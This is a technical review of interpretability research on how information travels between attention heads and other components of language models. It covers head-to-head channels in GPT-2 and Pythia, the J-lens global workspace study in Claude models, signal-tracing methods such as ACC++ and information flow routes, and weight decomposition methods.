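At first, pairs of heads that the IOI study had connected by experiment did not reliably score higher than random pairs. The weighted average above suggests why. Suppose two heads each use 64 equally strong directions and share exactly one, with the rest random relative to each other. The shared direction adds only $1/64\times 1/64$ to $C^2$, making it about 16% higher than chance. Ordinary variation between trained heads can easily hide a difference that small.

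*Talking Heads* solves this by applying the SVD to a head and scoring each of its 64 pieces separately. In the idealised case, the piece that carries the signal would then have a $C^2$ of 1/64, or 12 times chance. The real heads are much like this. In one inhibition head (layer 8, head 6), a single piece matched a name mover's query route five standard deviations better than the average piece did. The other three inhibition heads each had one dominant piece. A duplicate-token head in layer 3 had two, both matched to the values of the inhibition heads. These are potential channels of one and two dimensions in a 768-dimensional stream.

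To check that the model uses them, the researchers edited the weights, setting the singular value of one piece to zero. They measured the name mover's attention to "Mary" minus its attention to the first "John". Removing the best-matched piece from one inhibition head generally lowered this difference by 7 to 14%, although for one of the four heads it had little effect. Keeping only the best-matched piece in each of the four heads reduced the difference from about 0.7 to 0.3, while keeping only each head's strongest piece reduced it to 0.04. So the signal doesn't travel in the directions the heads write to most strongly. But removing the other 63 pieces from each head also removed more than half of the effect, so the four best-matched directions are only part of the connection.

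The researchers then took control of a channel. They replaced an inhibition head's output with a vector along its one important direction and varied the length and sign. In one direction the name mover avoided whichever name came first in the sentence, and in the other it avoided the second. The head's own attention no longer mattered, since the replacement contained nothing from the prompt. Pieces from other heads had no such effect. The message is therefore something like "first" or "second" and doesn't include a name, which fits the IOI study's finding that position matters more than the name. (Interventions of this kind have a known pitfall, the subspace patching illusion, in which a patch produces the expected behaviour through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.)

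*Talking Heads* found no dominant piece on the key route from a previous-token head to an induction head. The reason may be the size of the message rather than a flaw in the method. One direction is enough to encode "first or second", but a previous-token head has to pass on which of about 50,000 tokens came before, and it would be surprising if one or two directions were enough for that. If more are needed, the decomposition is good at exposing small messages, and channels that use many directions need another approach. Rotary position encodings, common in newer models, are a further obstacle. They rotate queries and keys relative to each other by an amount that depends on the distance between tokens, so there is no single $W_{QK}$ to decompose.

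Once researchers know the direction a reader uses, they can look for other components that write to it. The same paper scanned every earlier head for pieces that match the name mover's query route and found four heads that the IOI study had not linked to it. The best match was a head that seems to look for plausible continuations. Given "I saw the book. I am reading the", it put about 35% of its attention on the noun, compared with 5% when the verb didn't suit the noun. The potential channel is clear enough, but its importance is uncertain. Adding the head's direction to the stream raised the name mover's attention to the same word only from 9% to 12% on average, and the results were inconsistent across examples.

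### A list that fills its channel

The strongest result in *Talking Heads* concerns a failure one wouldn't have predicted from a list of components. In the Laundry List task, the prompt names some objects to buy, then repeats all but one in a different order, and the model has to supply the missing one. GPT-2 small gets worse as the list grows and tends to answer with the last object. The architecture doesn't require this, because attention can reach any earlier token equally easily.

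The inhibition heads are very active on this task and attend to the objects already repeated. One direction was enough to choose between two names but not among several objects. So the researchers took the important direction from each of three inhibition heads and tried a grid of points in the resulting three-dimensional space, with 21 values along each axis. At each point they recorded which object the name mover attended to most.

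Regions of the space corresponded to positions in the list. One region selected the first object, another selected the last, and each additional object had a wedge between them. At around 9 or 10 objects, the wedges became so thin that they started to break up. On this account, the channel has run out of room, so no setting can reliably select an object in the middle.

Steering the model into the right region raised its accuracy from 64% to 86% with three objects. With eight, accuracy rose to about 51%, roughly the unmodified model's accuracy with four. The researchers chose the region using the position of the correct answer, which in effect gave the model that position, so this isn't a way to make it better at lists. But the results suggest that two separate things go wrong. On short lists, the name mover can respond to the right signal, but the model often doesn't produce it. On long lists,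 even the right signal helps less.

Pythia and OPT, two families of open models, also get worse on longer lists, but more slowly, in models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. The largest Pythia model tested did well up to about ten objects. It is unknown whether that model uses a higher-capacity version of the same channel or a different mechanism. But in a Pythia model with 160 million parameters, the researchers found an inhibition head that sends information to a name mover head mainly through one direction.

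### Scoring every pair

*Talking Heads* started from a circuit that others had already traced. Wang instead scores every possible writer and reader in seven models, from 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters, without choosing a behaviour first. For GPT-2 small, the scoring takes 15 seconds on one consumer graphics card.

Such a large census needs a baseline, and Wang uses two. The first asks how $C^2$ would be distributed if someone kept the strength of every direction in both components but rotated one of them at random. Its average is $1/d$, and there is an exact formula for its variance. Against this baseline, few pairs of heads in trained models look random:

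| Route in GPT-2 small | Head pairs at least two standard deviations above chance | At least two below |
|---|---|---|
| Key | 55% | 34% |
| Query | 61% | 27% |
| Value | 25% | 65% |

In an untrained network of the same shape, about 2% of pairs fall above chance and about 2% fall below. The directions in the pairs below chance are closer to right angles than random directions would be. This would help a network limit crosstalk, but Wang leaves open why it is so much more common on the value route.

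The first baseline is of little use for picking out individual channels, because 47% of pairs are significantly above it. For the second baseline, Wang compares each pair with other trained pairs of the same route and the same distance in layers, and selects only the outliers, limiting the expected share of false discoveries to 5%. This leaves 1,051 of the 28,512 candidate connections between heads, compared with about 13,400 under the first baseline. The number of channels found in a network therefore depends heavily on the baseline. The second baseline also assumes that real channels are rare, so Wang doesn't use it where they clearly aren't, as with the token embeddings that nearly every head reads.

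The census also covers neurons. Of the 623 million candidate pairs of neurons in GPT-2 small, 140,927 have an absolute cosine of at least 0.2, whereas random directions would give about 14. The model also has 2,066 pairs above 0.5, where random directions would be expected to give none.

The map recovers the kind of key-route connection that the decomposition missed. One previous-token head in layer 4 is the strongest key-route writer into all five of GPT-2 small's induction heads, by the whole-matrix score. This fits the idea that the head's message spreads over many directions, because a whole-matrix score adds up many small matches that would not show up in any single piece. The scores are harder to interpret for the Pythia models, because those models use rotary encodings and Wang's formula has no term for the rotation.

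### Removing a community of heads

Wang ran a clustering algorithm on the selected connections between heads to see whether the map corresponds to anything the model does. The algorithm produced five communities. In all ten runs with different random seeds, one community contained all five induction heads and two of the three name movers.

The copying test used prompts of 128 random tokens followed by an exact repeat. The model can't predict the first half, but it can predict the second by copying, so the drop in loss between the halves measures how well it copies. Loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct next token, measured in nats. In the intact model, the drop was 12.4 nats.

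Freezing all 30 heads of the community at their average outputs removed 94.7% of this drop. Freezing random sets with the same number of heads in each layer removed a median of 1.9%. Freezing only the five induction heads removed 60.8%, so studying those five alone would miss much of the mechanism. Freezing only the other 25 removed 72.9%. Some of the 25 are backups that contribute little until others fail. Freezing the previous-token head by itself removed 1.9% and freezing the remaining 24 removed 13.5%, far less than the 72.9% removed by freezing all 25 together.

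GPT-2 medium gave an even sharper contrast, with 93.4% for the community, 4.7% for its five main induction heads and 2.0% for random sets. The results from some other models are much weaker. In GPT-Neo, an open model about the size of GPT-2 small, even random sets removed most of the copying. In GPT-2 large, the community had 184 heads, and freezing it badly damaged ordinary text prediction. In the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, the community contained 443 of the 1,024 heads, which is rather large for a community.

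Even the clean results support a narrower claim than the channel view. Wang froze heads, so the experiment shows that a boundary drawn from the weights encloses most of the copying machinery, but not that the particular channels inside it carry the messages. Someone who prefers subcircuits could accept these results and describe the map as a way to find candidate components with little compute.

Wang ranked GPT-2 small's neurons by how well their output weights match the input weights of the induction heads. Freezing the top 1,000 neurons, or 2.7% of the total, removed 19.5% of copying, compared with 0.1% for random neurons from the same layers. Freezing only the top 100 removed less than 1%. The match in the weights therefore predicts which neurons matter, but their influence is spread across many neurons.

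### Deleting two directions

Wang also tested directions themselves by deleting two of them. For each possible direction, the method adds up its coupling with every head and with the matrices that handle the model's inputs and outputs. It takes the ten directions with the highest totals and picks the two most specific to a token's position rather than its identity. For the Pythia models, which have no positional embedding matrix, this last step uses activations as well as weights. The deletion replaces the stream $h$ with $h-VV^\top h$, where the columns of $V$ are the two directions, at the input to every layer and before the final output.

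Copying collapsed in all six models tested, but so did everything else, to varying degrees. GPT-Neo was left out because deleting random directions already broke it. The last column below shows the factor by which the typical probability of the correct next token falls, calculated from the rise in loss on ordinary text.

| Model | Copying removed | Rise in text loss (nats) | Fall in probability |
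|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 92.3% | 1.6 | 5-fold |
| GPT-2 medium | 82.5% | 3.4 | 30-fold |
| GPT-2 large | 81.8% | 1.3 | 4-fold |
| Pythia 160M | 95.8% | 8.1 | 3,300-fold |
| Pythia 2.8B | 85.9% | 9.7 | 16,000-fold |
| Pythia 6.9B | 89.5% | 8.6 | 5,400-fold |

Guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of about 10.8 nats, so a rise of 8 or 9 nats means the model has more or less stopped working as a language model. Its failure to copy is therefore unsurprising. Deleting two random directions raised the Pythia models' loss by at most 0.2 nats, so the chosen directions are clearly important, but the experiment can't show that they are important for copying in particular.

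The GPT-2 results are better evidence. Some rise in loss is expected, because ordinary text contains repetition, which a model that can't copy predicts less well. But in the community experiment, freezing the 30 heads in GPT-2 small removed slightly more copying than the deletion did and raised loss by only 0.5 nats, so most of the deletion's 1.6-nat rise probably comes from damage to something other than copying. Still, Wang's method found a more selective pair of directions than the two with the most variance in the model's activations, whose deletion removed less copying and raised loss by 7.0 nats. The method did not find a more selective pair in the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, where deleting the two main positional directions removed slightly more copying and did less harm.

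### A broadcast format in larger models

The evidence so far comes from small and fairly old models, but *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* looks for shared directions in Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. The title refers to a neuroscience theory that the brain posts a small amount of information to a common workspace that many processes can use. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (July 2026) introduces the result by distinguishing thoughts that people have access to from processing that they don't. The study takes no position on whether the models have experiences, and its evidence about routing doesn't depend on the analogy to the brain.

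The method, called the Jacobian lens or J-lens, assigns a direction in each layer to every token in the vocabulary. The researchers measured how a small change to the stream at one position affects the final stream at that position and all later ones, and averaged over positions and 1,000 prompts:

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad t'\ge t$$

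Multiplying this by the matrix that turns the final stream into token scores gives one direction per token. Pushing along the "spider" direction makes the model more likely, on average, to produce "spider" now or later. Averaging removes effects peculiar to one context. Each direction is roughly a potential channel read by the rest of the network as a whole, although estimating it requires running the model, not just examining its weights.

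There are more tokens than dimensions, so these directions together can cover the entire stream. The J-space therefore includes only vectors that are positively weighted sums of a few of the directions, usually no more than 25.

The researchers tested what the directions do by swapping them. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answers "8", and "spider" appears in the J-lens at intermediate layers although it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers exchanged the stream's coordinates along "spider" and "ant" and left everything at right angles to those two directions unchanged. The answer changed to "6". Over 50 such questions, swaps produced the intended new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept worked earlier in the network than swapping the answer did, by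 about 17% of its depth. This suggests that later layers look up the number of legs, rather than that the "ant" direction simply contains some "6".

A broadcast channel should carry the same message to many downstream computations. The researchers used the same edit to swap "France" for "China" in prompts about a country's capital, language and continent, and the model gave the correct answers for China. Across 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, and doubling the strength of the edit raised this to 101. These results are well short of a universal format. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words, and failures were concentrated in cases where the original concept was only weakly present in the J-space.

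The weights also show signs of broadcasting. In the middle layers, MLPs amplify J-lens directions about ten times as much as random directions, but they don't amplify the output directions of individual neurons more than random ones. Certain attention heads copy J-lens directions from one position to another with unusual strength and accuracy. Ablating the top 1% of them changed the model's top prediction at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for random heads. But when the researchers planted a concept in the stream and asked the model what it had detected, ablating these heads reduced the rate of correct reports from 54% to 9%.

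### What stays outside the J-space

Information also travels through the model by routes outside the J-space. In one experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model switched from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" was present in the J-lens in both cases, so the model reads the same information from different places for different tasks.

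Removing the ten most active J-lens directions at every position also gave evidence for channels. It badly impaired multi-step reasoning, and nearly eliminated it when the researchers removed the directions over a wide band of layers, but it barely affected performance on multiple-choice questions and sentiment classification. The study also split the representation of each intermediate concept in reasoning into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The part inside carried only about 10 to 15% of the variance, yet swapping it changed the answer 61% of the time. Swapping the remainder changed the answer 28% of the time, which dropped to 6% when the researchers stopped the remainder from feeding back into the J-space.

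*Verbalizable Representations* also finds a limit on capacity. About 25 J-lens directions are active at a typical position and account for less than 10% of the variance in the stream, but they don't necessarily correspond to 25 separate ideas. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present in the J-space at any point, counting a word if it appeared at any of the relevant layers. At a single layer, the number was one or two. When the list was 80 animals, nearly all were present after the model had read the first few, including those it hadn't read yet. The obvious interpretation is that the model was representing the category, and that this made the individual animals appear too. Words that drop out of the J-space may still be available, because attention can go back to where they occurred.

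The J-lens has important limitations. It only covers concepts that are single tokens, so a failed swap can mean either that the model doesn't use the J-space for that concept or that the token's direction is a poor match for what the model does use. The researchers can't tell which explains the failures with number words. The readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. Because the directions overlap, the same vector can be written as many different combinations of them, and the limit of 25 is partly a matter of choice. Outsiders can't repeat the interventions on Claude's internals, but they can try the method on other models. *J-Space*, an explainer on Hugging Face, sets out to reproduce a small example on an open model.

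### Capacity, interference and other readers

Channels explain some things that are hard even to state in terms of subcircuits, such as the Laundry List failure. The inhibition heads and the name mover are the same, and connected in the same way, with three objects as with twelve, so a diagram of them doesn't explain the difference in performance. A channel can explain it, because its three dimensions have to hold a separate region for each object.

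Interference also favors the channel description. In the width-3 example, two kinds of ablation disagreed about whether component D belongs to the subcircuit. The channel description instead records that D's output has a composition score of 0.6 with B's input, and that D adds a constant amount to what B receives, enough to push B over its threshold. Whether D counts as a member of the subcircuit then depends only on how "member" is defined.

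A subcircuit for one task also leaves out any other components that read the same directions, because they don't affect that task. This matters for editing a model, since an edit can affect those components too. Changing the message on a private channel affects only one reader, but changing "France" to "China" in a broadcast format affects the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent together. Weight-based maps are well suited to finding such readers because researchers don't have to think of the right task first.

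These matches show only potential channels, as Wang concedes, not whether any information passes through them. Some of the evidence goes a bit further. On ordinary text, the activity of strongly matched neurons in GPT-2 small has a median absolute correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs. But two neurons can fire together because both respond to a third component, and the head that best matched the name mover's queries barely changed where the name mover attended. Four of the five communities in Wang's map of GPT-2 small still have no known function, and finding those functions will take experiments on the running model.

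## The case for using both, or smaller units than either

Several research groups have tried to combine the two units by finding the channels in a running model and treating the subcircuit as the chain of channels that led to the model's answer. This is meant to fill a gap in each approach, since a map of potential channels doesn't show which ones carry anything that matters, and a circuit diagram doesn't show what its edges carry. On this view, channels and subcircuits describe different aspects of the same system.

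A less conciliatory position is that heads and layers are the wrong parts to study, because one head can do several jobs and one job can involve several heads. If so, researchers should extract better parts from the network before arguing about whether to list the heads or the connections between them.

### Following signals back to their writers

It's easy to ask which earlier heads changed a later head's input, but the answer is nearly all of them. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, found that most earlier heads in GPT-2 small write at least a little into the directions that any given head reads. To find the contributions that matter, they start from the later head. When it attends from position $t$ to position $t'$, the SVD of its query-key matrix $W_{QK}$ splits the score before scaling into a sum of 64 numbers:

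$$h_t^\top W_{QK}h_{t'}=\sum_{k=1}^{64}\sigma_k\,(u_k^\top h_t)(v_k^\top h_{t'})$$

Here $u_k$ is a direction on the query side, $v_k$ is the matching direction on the key side and $\sigma_k$ is the strength of the pair. A term is large only if the stream at $t$ has a component along $u_k$ and the stream at $t'$ has a component along $v_k$. *Talking Heads* also applied the SVD to attention heads but mostly compared weights with weights, whereas these terms change with the prompt.

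Franco and Crovella treat the largest group of terms that adds up to zero or less as noise, and keep the rest as the signal. Suppose a head had only the six terms 12, 7, 2, 1, −1 and −3. The last four add up to −1, so they are noise. The first two are the signal, and they add up to 19, close to the full score of 18. In the real heads, the signal usually has 20 or fewer of the 64 terms, and often just two or three.

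The number of terms a head uses depends on what it has to detect. A previous-token head in layer 4 mostly uses a single term, since it only has to detect that two positions are adjacent. A duplicate-token head in layer 3 uses many terms, because checking whether two tokens are identical involves all of their dimensions.

Franco and Crovella use the signal's directions to find the earlier heads that wrote it. They project every earlier head's output onto those directions and keep the smallest set of heads that supplies 70% of the total. If one of those heads puts more than half of its attention on a single token, they repeat the procedure from that head. The trace requires one run of the model and no contrasting prompts.

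They traced 256 IOI prompts, starting from the three name movers, and kept only the most frequent edges. About half of the heads in the resulting graph belonged to the known IOI circuit (precision 0.52), and the graph included about two thirds of that circuit's heads (recall 0.69). These scores would be mediocre if the known circuit were complete, but some of the extra heads seem to play a real part in the task. For example, one in layer 2 attends to the verb and feeds both a previous-token head and an inhibition head.

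To test individual edges, Franco and Crovella subtracted the signal from the stream or added a second copy of it. Subtracting it made the model worse at the task for almost every edge, and adding it generally made the model better. The changes typically altered the length of the stream vector by less than 1%. They made each change either in the writer's output, where every later component can read it, or only in the input to one reader. Changing the writer's output sometimes had the larger effect, presumably because several readers share the signal. A single experiment can therefore show both that an edge belongs in the subcircuit and whether its channel is private.

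### From ACC to ACC++

The 2024 rule sorts terms by size, which is only a rough guide to what causes the head to attend. In 2025 the same two researchers restated the goal as finding a small set of contributions whose removal would stop the head attending to the token. They called this attention-causal communication (ACC). *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) identifies two weaknesses in ACC and corrects them in a new version, ACC++.

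First, ACC chose the directions and the writers separately, so its signals had more dimensions than they needed. ACC++ treats each pairing of a writer and a direction as a separate candidate. Second, ACC used a linear stand-in for softmax, the step that turns a head's scores into attention weights adding up to 1. Softmax depends only on the differences between tokens' scores, so a contribution that raises every score equally has no effect. ACC++ ranks the candidates by their estimated effect on the attention weight, using integrated gradients, which average the slope over a range of values rather than taking it at one point. It then removes candidates from the top of the list, recalculating the attention each time, until the weight falls below a threshold.

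ACC++ also avoids a problem that rotary position encodings caused for earlier SVD methods. It applies the rotation to the token vectors instead of the matrix, which leaves a single $W_{QK}$ per head to decompose. The method therefore works on newer models such as Google's Gemma-2 2B.

The graphs for IOI prompts became much smaller, especially in the largest model:

| Model | Nodes, ACC | Nodes, ACC++ | Edges, ACC | Edges, ACC++ |
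|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 |
| Pythia 160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 |

Across all the tasks and models Franco and colleagues compared, the number of nodes fell by a factor of 1.6 to 15. Most signals now use a single direction. But the method tests whether the contributions explain where a head attends, a narrower question than whether the graph explains the model's answer. Ablating ACC++ signals often but not always measurably affected IOI performance. The trace also stops at MLPs, so it can show that an MLP wrote a signal but not which earlier components caused it to.

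Franco and colleagues then had a language model describe each signal based on the passages where it was strongest. A description passed if a judge model accepted it significantly more often for those passages than for random ones. The pass rate was 63% in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia 160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. This is a weak test because the comparison passages were random, yet most descriptions for Gemma-2 2B, the largest model, failed it.

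### The same head with different messages

The best evidence for using both units comes from comparing prompts. In some IOI prompts the recipient's name comes first ("Justin and Daniel ... Daniel gave a snack to"), and in others it comes second ("Jack and Kelly ... Jack gave a basketball to"). Franco and colleagues traced each prompt separately and grouped the traces by how many edges and directions they shared. The traces for GPT-2 small split cleanly by name order. One name mover, head 9 in layer 9, appears in both groups but receives very different signals in each.

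When the recipient comes second, four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal automatically described as "second item in a parallel pair". An inhibition head writes the matching signal at the final "to", and the name mover attends to "Kelly" because the two match. When the recipient comes first, this can't work, and the name mover relies on more general cues about parallel structure. A list of heads would miss this difference, since the same name mover does the same job in both cases. A list of channels would show it, but wouldn't explain why both signals lead to a copied name.

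In the toy network of width 3, replacing component A changed the subcircuit but left B's channel unchanged. Here a real model does roughly the reverse, keeping a component but changing what reaches it. This pattern doesn't hold in every model, since the traces for Pythia 160M grouped by the prompt's wording instead of the order of the names.

Translated prompts give a similar result. Franco and colleagues traced IOI in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese in mGPT, a multilingual model. The traces grouped first by the order of the names and then by language, so the languages share some signals but not all. Traces differed more between languages that were further apart, with a correlation of 0.88 for family relationship and 0.83 for syntax. Four languages make only six pairs, so Franco and colleagues call this result suggestive.

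### Routes through the residual stream

Signal tracing begins with the directions that a reader uses. Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, instead ask which vectors make up most of each sum in the residual stream. A node in their graph is the stream at one token position, after an attention block or after a full layer. An edge is an operation that adds a vector to it, or the connection that carries the old value forward. If the stream $y$ is a sum of vectors $z_1,\dots,z_m$, the closeness of each vector to the sum is

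$$\text{proximity}(z_j,y)=\max\left(\lVert y\rVert_1-\lVert z_j-y\rVert_1,\;0\right)$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. An edge's importance is its share of the total proximity. Starting from the final prediction, the algorithm works backwards and keeps every edge whose importance exceeds a threshold.

In this report's terms, such a route measures traffic rather than statistical information flow, and it includes traffic that no component reads. In the toy network, component A writes $(2,0,0)$. If the rest of the stream is $(1,3,0)$, the sum is $(3,3,0)$ and A's importance is one third. If A writes $(2,0,5)$ instead, its importance rises to 64%, although B reads nothing along the third axis and still gets 1.6 from A. The measure also gives zero to any vector that points directly against the sum, so a component that works by suppressing something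 may drop out of the route.

But the method is fast and works on any prediction. Ferrando and Voita needed about 5 seconds for a batch of 50 IOI examples, compared with 8 minutes for ACDC, the automated patching search. They took the second figure from the ACDC paper instead of rerunning ACDC, so the hundredfold advantage is approximate. They also applied the method to Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and found heads that were active mainly on code or on multilingual text.

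On IOI, the routes mostly contained heads from the known circuit, along with several that were active on nearly every prompt. Ferrando and Voita removed those extra heads by subtracting the results for sentences with three different names. The routes can therefore show both everything that contributed to a prediction and the parts specific to the task.

Ferrando and Voita also use the Greater-Than task, in which the model has to supply a year later than the starting year, to argue that patching is fragile. The original study replaced the starting year with one ending in 01. Ferrando and Voita found that the heads important for the task were just as important with 01, but less important with 00. Their explanation is that the model still has to compare years to choose one after 01, so 01 is a poor contrast. This doesn't necessarily contradict the patching result, because patching detects changes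 in the message a head passes on, while the importance score doesn't. For example, a head can contribute equally in both cases while passing on "above 41" when the starting year is 1741 and "above 01" when it is 1701.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Same but Different*, used both methods to compare English with Chinese. On IOI the two methods largely agreed. In the multilingual model BLOOM-560M, how often each head appeared in the routes correlated at 0.72 between the two languages, compared with 0.48 between IOI and an unrelated task in English. Path patching also found heads with the familiar roles, such as inhibition and name moving, in both languages.

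The methods gave different results on a past-tense task in a small Qwen model. English prompts of the form "Now I walk. Yesterday I also" require "walked", whereas the Chinese verb doesn't change, so there was no comparable pair of Chinese prompts for path patching. In English, patching found two heads that favour past-tense verbs but missed the heads that copy the verb itself, because both prompts in a pair need the same verb. Zhang and colleagues found the copy heads by measuring how strongly each head raised the scores of the verbs' forms. The copy head they highlight was often active in the routes for both languages, while one of the past-tense heads was often active only in English. The routes have the opposite weakness to patching because they tend to produce larger circuits with more generic components.

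Zhang and colleagues conclude that a multilingual model uses one circuit for the same grammatical process in two languages, while Franco and colleagues find language-specific signals. The studies cover different languages and mostly different models, but their findings are compatible, because heads that do the same job in both languages can receive different signals in each.

### Choosing a subcircuit by narrowing its channels

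Bian, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *IBCircuit*, combine the units differently, by restricting how much can pass through each component and seeing which restrictions the task can tolerate. They take the idea from the information bottleneck, a method for compressing data while keeping whatever helps to predict a target. With $Y$ for the full model's output, $G$ for the whole network and $C$ for the subcircuit, the aim is to minimise

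$$-I(Y;C)+\beta\,I(G;C)$$

The first term rewards a subcircuit that is informative about the output, and the second penalises it for retaining information from the rest of the network. The constant $\beta$ sets the balance. Neither quantity is practical to compute exactly, so the researchers use bounds on them. To put this into practice, they give each component a gate $\lambda_i$ between 0 and 1 and replace its output $h_i$ with

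$$\hat h_i=\lambda_i h_i+(1-\lambda_i)\,\epsilon_i$$

where $\epsilon_i$ is random noise with the same mean and variance as $h_i$. They train all the gates together, then keep the components whose gates stayed most open. A second version puts a gate on every edge.

Each gate is a noisy channel. If one number in the component's output has a normal distribution, the gate lets through $\tfrac12\log_2\!\left(1+\lambda^2/(1-\lambda)^2\right)$ bits of it. That's about 3.2 bits at $\lambda=0.9$, half a bit at 0.5 and less than 0.01 bits at 0.1.

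On IOI, the method recovered the known heads better than the baselines did. On Greater-Than, it did worse than ACDC when both kept only a few heads, but better when both selected edges. In GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, it outperformed edge attribution patching on IOI while keeping between 30,000 and 70,000 of 2.2 million edges. Bian and colleagues didn't need contrasting prompts to train the gates, but they used such prompts to test the resulting subcircuits. Although the method uses information theory, it still produces an ordinary subcircuit. An open gate shows that the task needs a lot of what the component sends, but doesn't identify the message.

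### Pathways and mechanisms

The philosopher of science Lauren Ross (2021), in *Causal Concepts in Biology*, gives a more general reason to keep two kinds of explanation. She argues that biologists use "mechanism" and "pathway" for different things. Describing a mechanism means taking a system apart and showing how the parts interact to produce its behaviour. A pathway is more like a road map, giving the order of the steps a substance or signal goes through, such as the sequence of chemicals in the breakdown of sugar, and leaving out most of the detail about how each step works. Biologists look for mechanisms by examining smaller and smaller parts, but they can find a pathway by following something through the system, for instance with a radioactive label.

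In a trained network, we can know that information about the repeated name goes from the duplicate-token heads through the inhibition heads to the name movers without knowing how any of those heads computes its output. That is enough to predict that disabling the inhibition heads will cause errors. But to explain why a head detects duplicates, we have to look inside it.

But subcircuits don't correspond neatly to mechanisms, or channels to pathways. A channel is a single link, while a pathway is a whole route. Many published subcircuits also resemble pathways. The IOI diagram shows the order of the heads and a short label for each, but little about how their weights produce the result. The diagram of the quotation-mark subcircuit in a weight-sparse model is much closer to a mechanism because it shows individual weights.

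The comparison is weakest for what passes along the route. A labelled carbon atom remains the same atom as it moves between molecules. In the IOI circuit, information about where "John" first appeared becomes a signal that steers attention, and the final output is "Mary", a name that the duplicate-token heads had no part in finding. Signal tracing follows the causes of each head's attention, so it doesn't need a single message to stay intact along the whole route. But it has to decompose each reading head's query-key matrix, which is part of the mechanism, before it can find the route. Ross's distinction therefore supports having two kinds of explanation, but in networks it's hard to find one without studying the other.

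### Learned features as nodes

All the methods so far use heads and MLPs as their units. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic introduced attribution graphs, which use learned features instead. The researchers first train a transcoder, a separate network that imitates the model's MLPs with a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. In their cross-layer version, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Substituting the transcoder for the MLPs gives a "replacement model" that is easier to analyze.

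Each graph covers one prompt. Its nodes are the input tokens, the possible outputs, and the features active at each token position. An edge is the direct contribution of one node to another. The researchers hold the attention weights and the normalisation at their values from the original run, so that the path from one feature to the next is linear and the contributions add up. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph can show features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which help to produce "Austin".

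The graph still has two gaps. The transcoder imitates the MLPs imperfectly, so the graph includes error nodes for the difference, which restore the correct totals but have no interpretation. The attention weights are also fixed, so the graph can't explain why a head attended where it did. ACC++ explains that but has a gap at the MLPs, so the two methods are nearly complementary. Franco and colleagues have also traced a Dallas prompt, in Gemma-2 2B.

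A more basic objection is that the features belong to the transcoder rather than the model. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) argue in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that this makes it hard to relate an explanation based on these features to the weights that do the computing. They also point to feature splitting, in which a larger transcoder replaces one broad feature with several narrow ones. In the extreme case, a transcoder could assign a separate feature to every training example and reproduce the model's behaviour without explaining it.

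### Taking the weights apart

Braun and colleagues, working with the interpretability company Goodfire, decompose the weights themselves. They write each weight matrix as

$$W=\sum_c U_cV_c^\top+\Delta$$

where each term in the sum is a subcomponent that reads along one direction, $V_c$, and writes along another, $U_c$. The remainder $\Delta$ guarantees that everything adds up to the original matrix, and training keeps it small. Unlike the pieces of an SVD, these don't have to be at right angles, and there can be more of them than the matrix has dimensions. Training decides where they point.

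The method trains for simple subcomponents, only a few of which the model needs for any given input. A second network estimates which ones are necessary for each input. The method then weakens the others in various combinations and checks that the output stays the same. Removing all of them together would be too easy a test, because their effects can cancel out. If one subcomponent adds 5 to a value and another subtracts 5, removing both leaves the value unchanged, but removing only one changes it. So the method also searches for the combinations that change the output most. This search gives the method its full name, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD).

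Braun and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. It produced about 10,000 subcomponents that were ever active, and the model needed an average of 205 of them at each token position. In their attribution graphs, a node is a subcomponent at one position. An edge's value is the source's activation multiplied by the source's estimated importance and by the rate at which the target's activation changes with the source's. They block effects that pass through other subcomponents, so the edge measures only direct influence. Like edge attribution patching, this method summarises a nonlinear relationship with its slope at one point, which may be misleading elsewhere.

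A substantial error remains. The original model has a loss of 2.71 on ordinary text, compared with 2.72 when all the subcomponents are switched on and $\Delta$ is left out. Randomly weakening the supposedly unnecessary subcomponents raises the loss to 2.84, which the original model had reached after 27% of its training. Keeping only the subcomponents with an estimated importance above 0.5 gives a loss of 3.02, which the original model had reached after 8%. A long enough search for damaging combinations breaks the model completely, although Braun and colleagues don't think that total resistance to such a search is necessarily desirable.

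Their analysis of "The princess lost her crown" shows how this error affects a subcircuit. After "lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. A graph of six subcomponents raises this to 0.895 and has an appealing interpretation, with one path carrying "female" forward from "princess" and another detecting a verb likely to precede a pronoun. But when the search picks the worst setting for everything outside the graph, the probability falls below 0.0005. Under the same test, a graph of 150 subcomponents gives 0.443, which is much better but still below the model's probability. The small graph's higher original probability is itself a warning sign, because it comes from leaving out the paths that favour other words. Braun and colleagues suspect that the same problem affects much of the work that finds subcircuits without an adversarial test.

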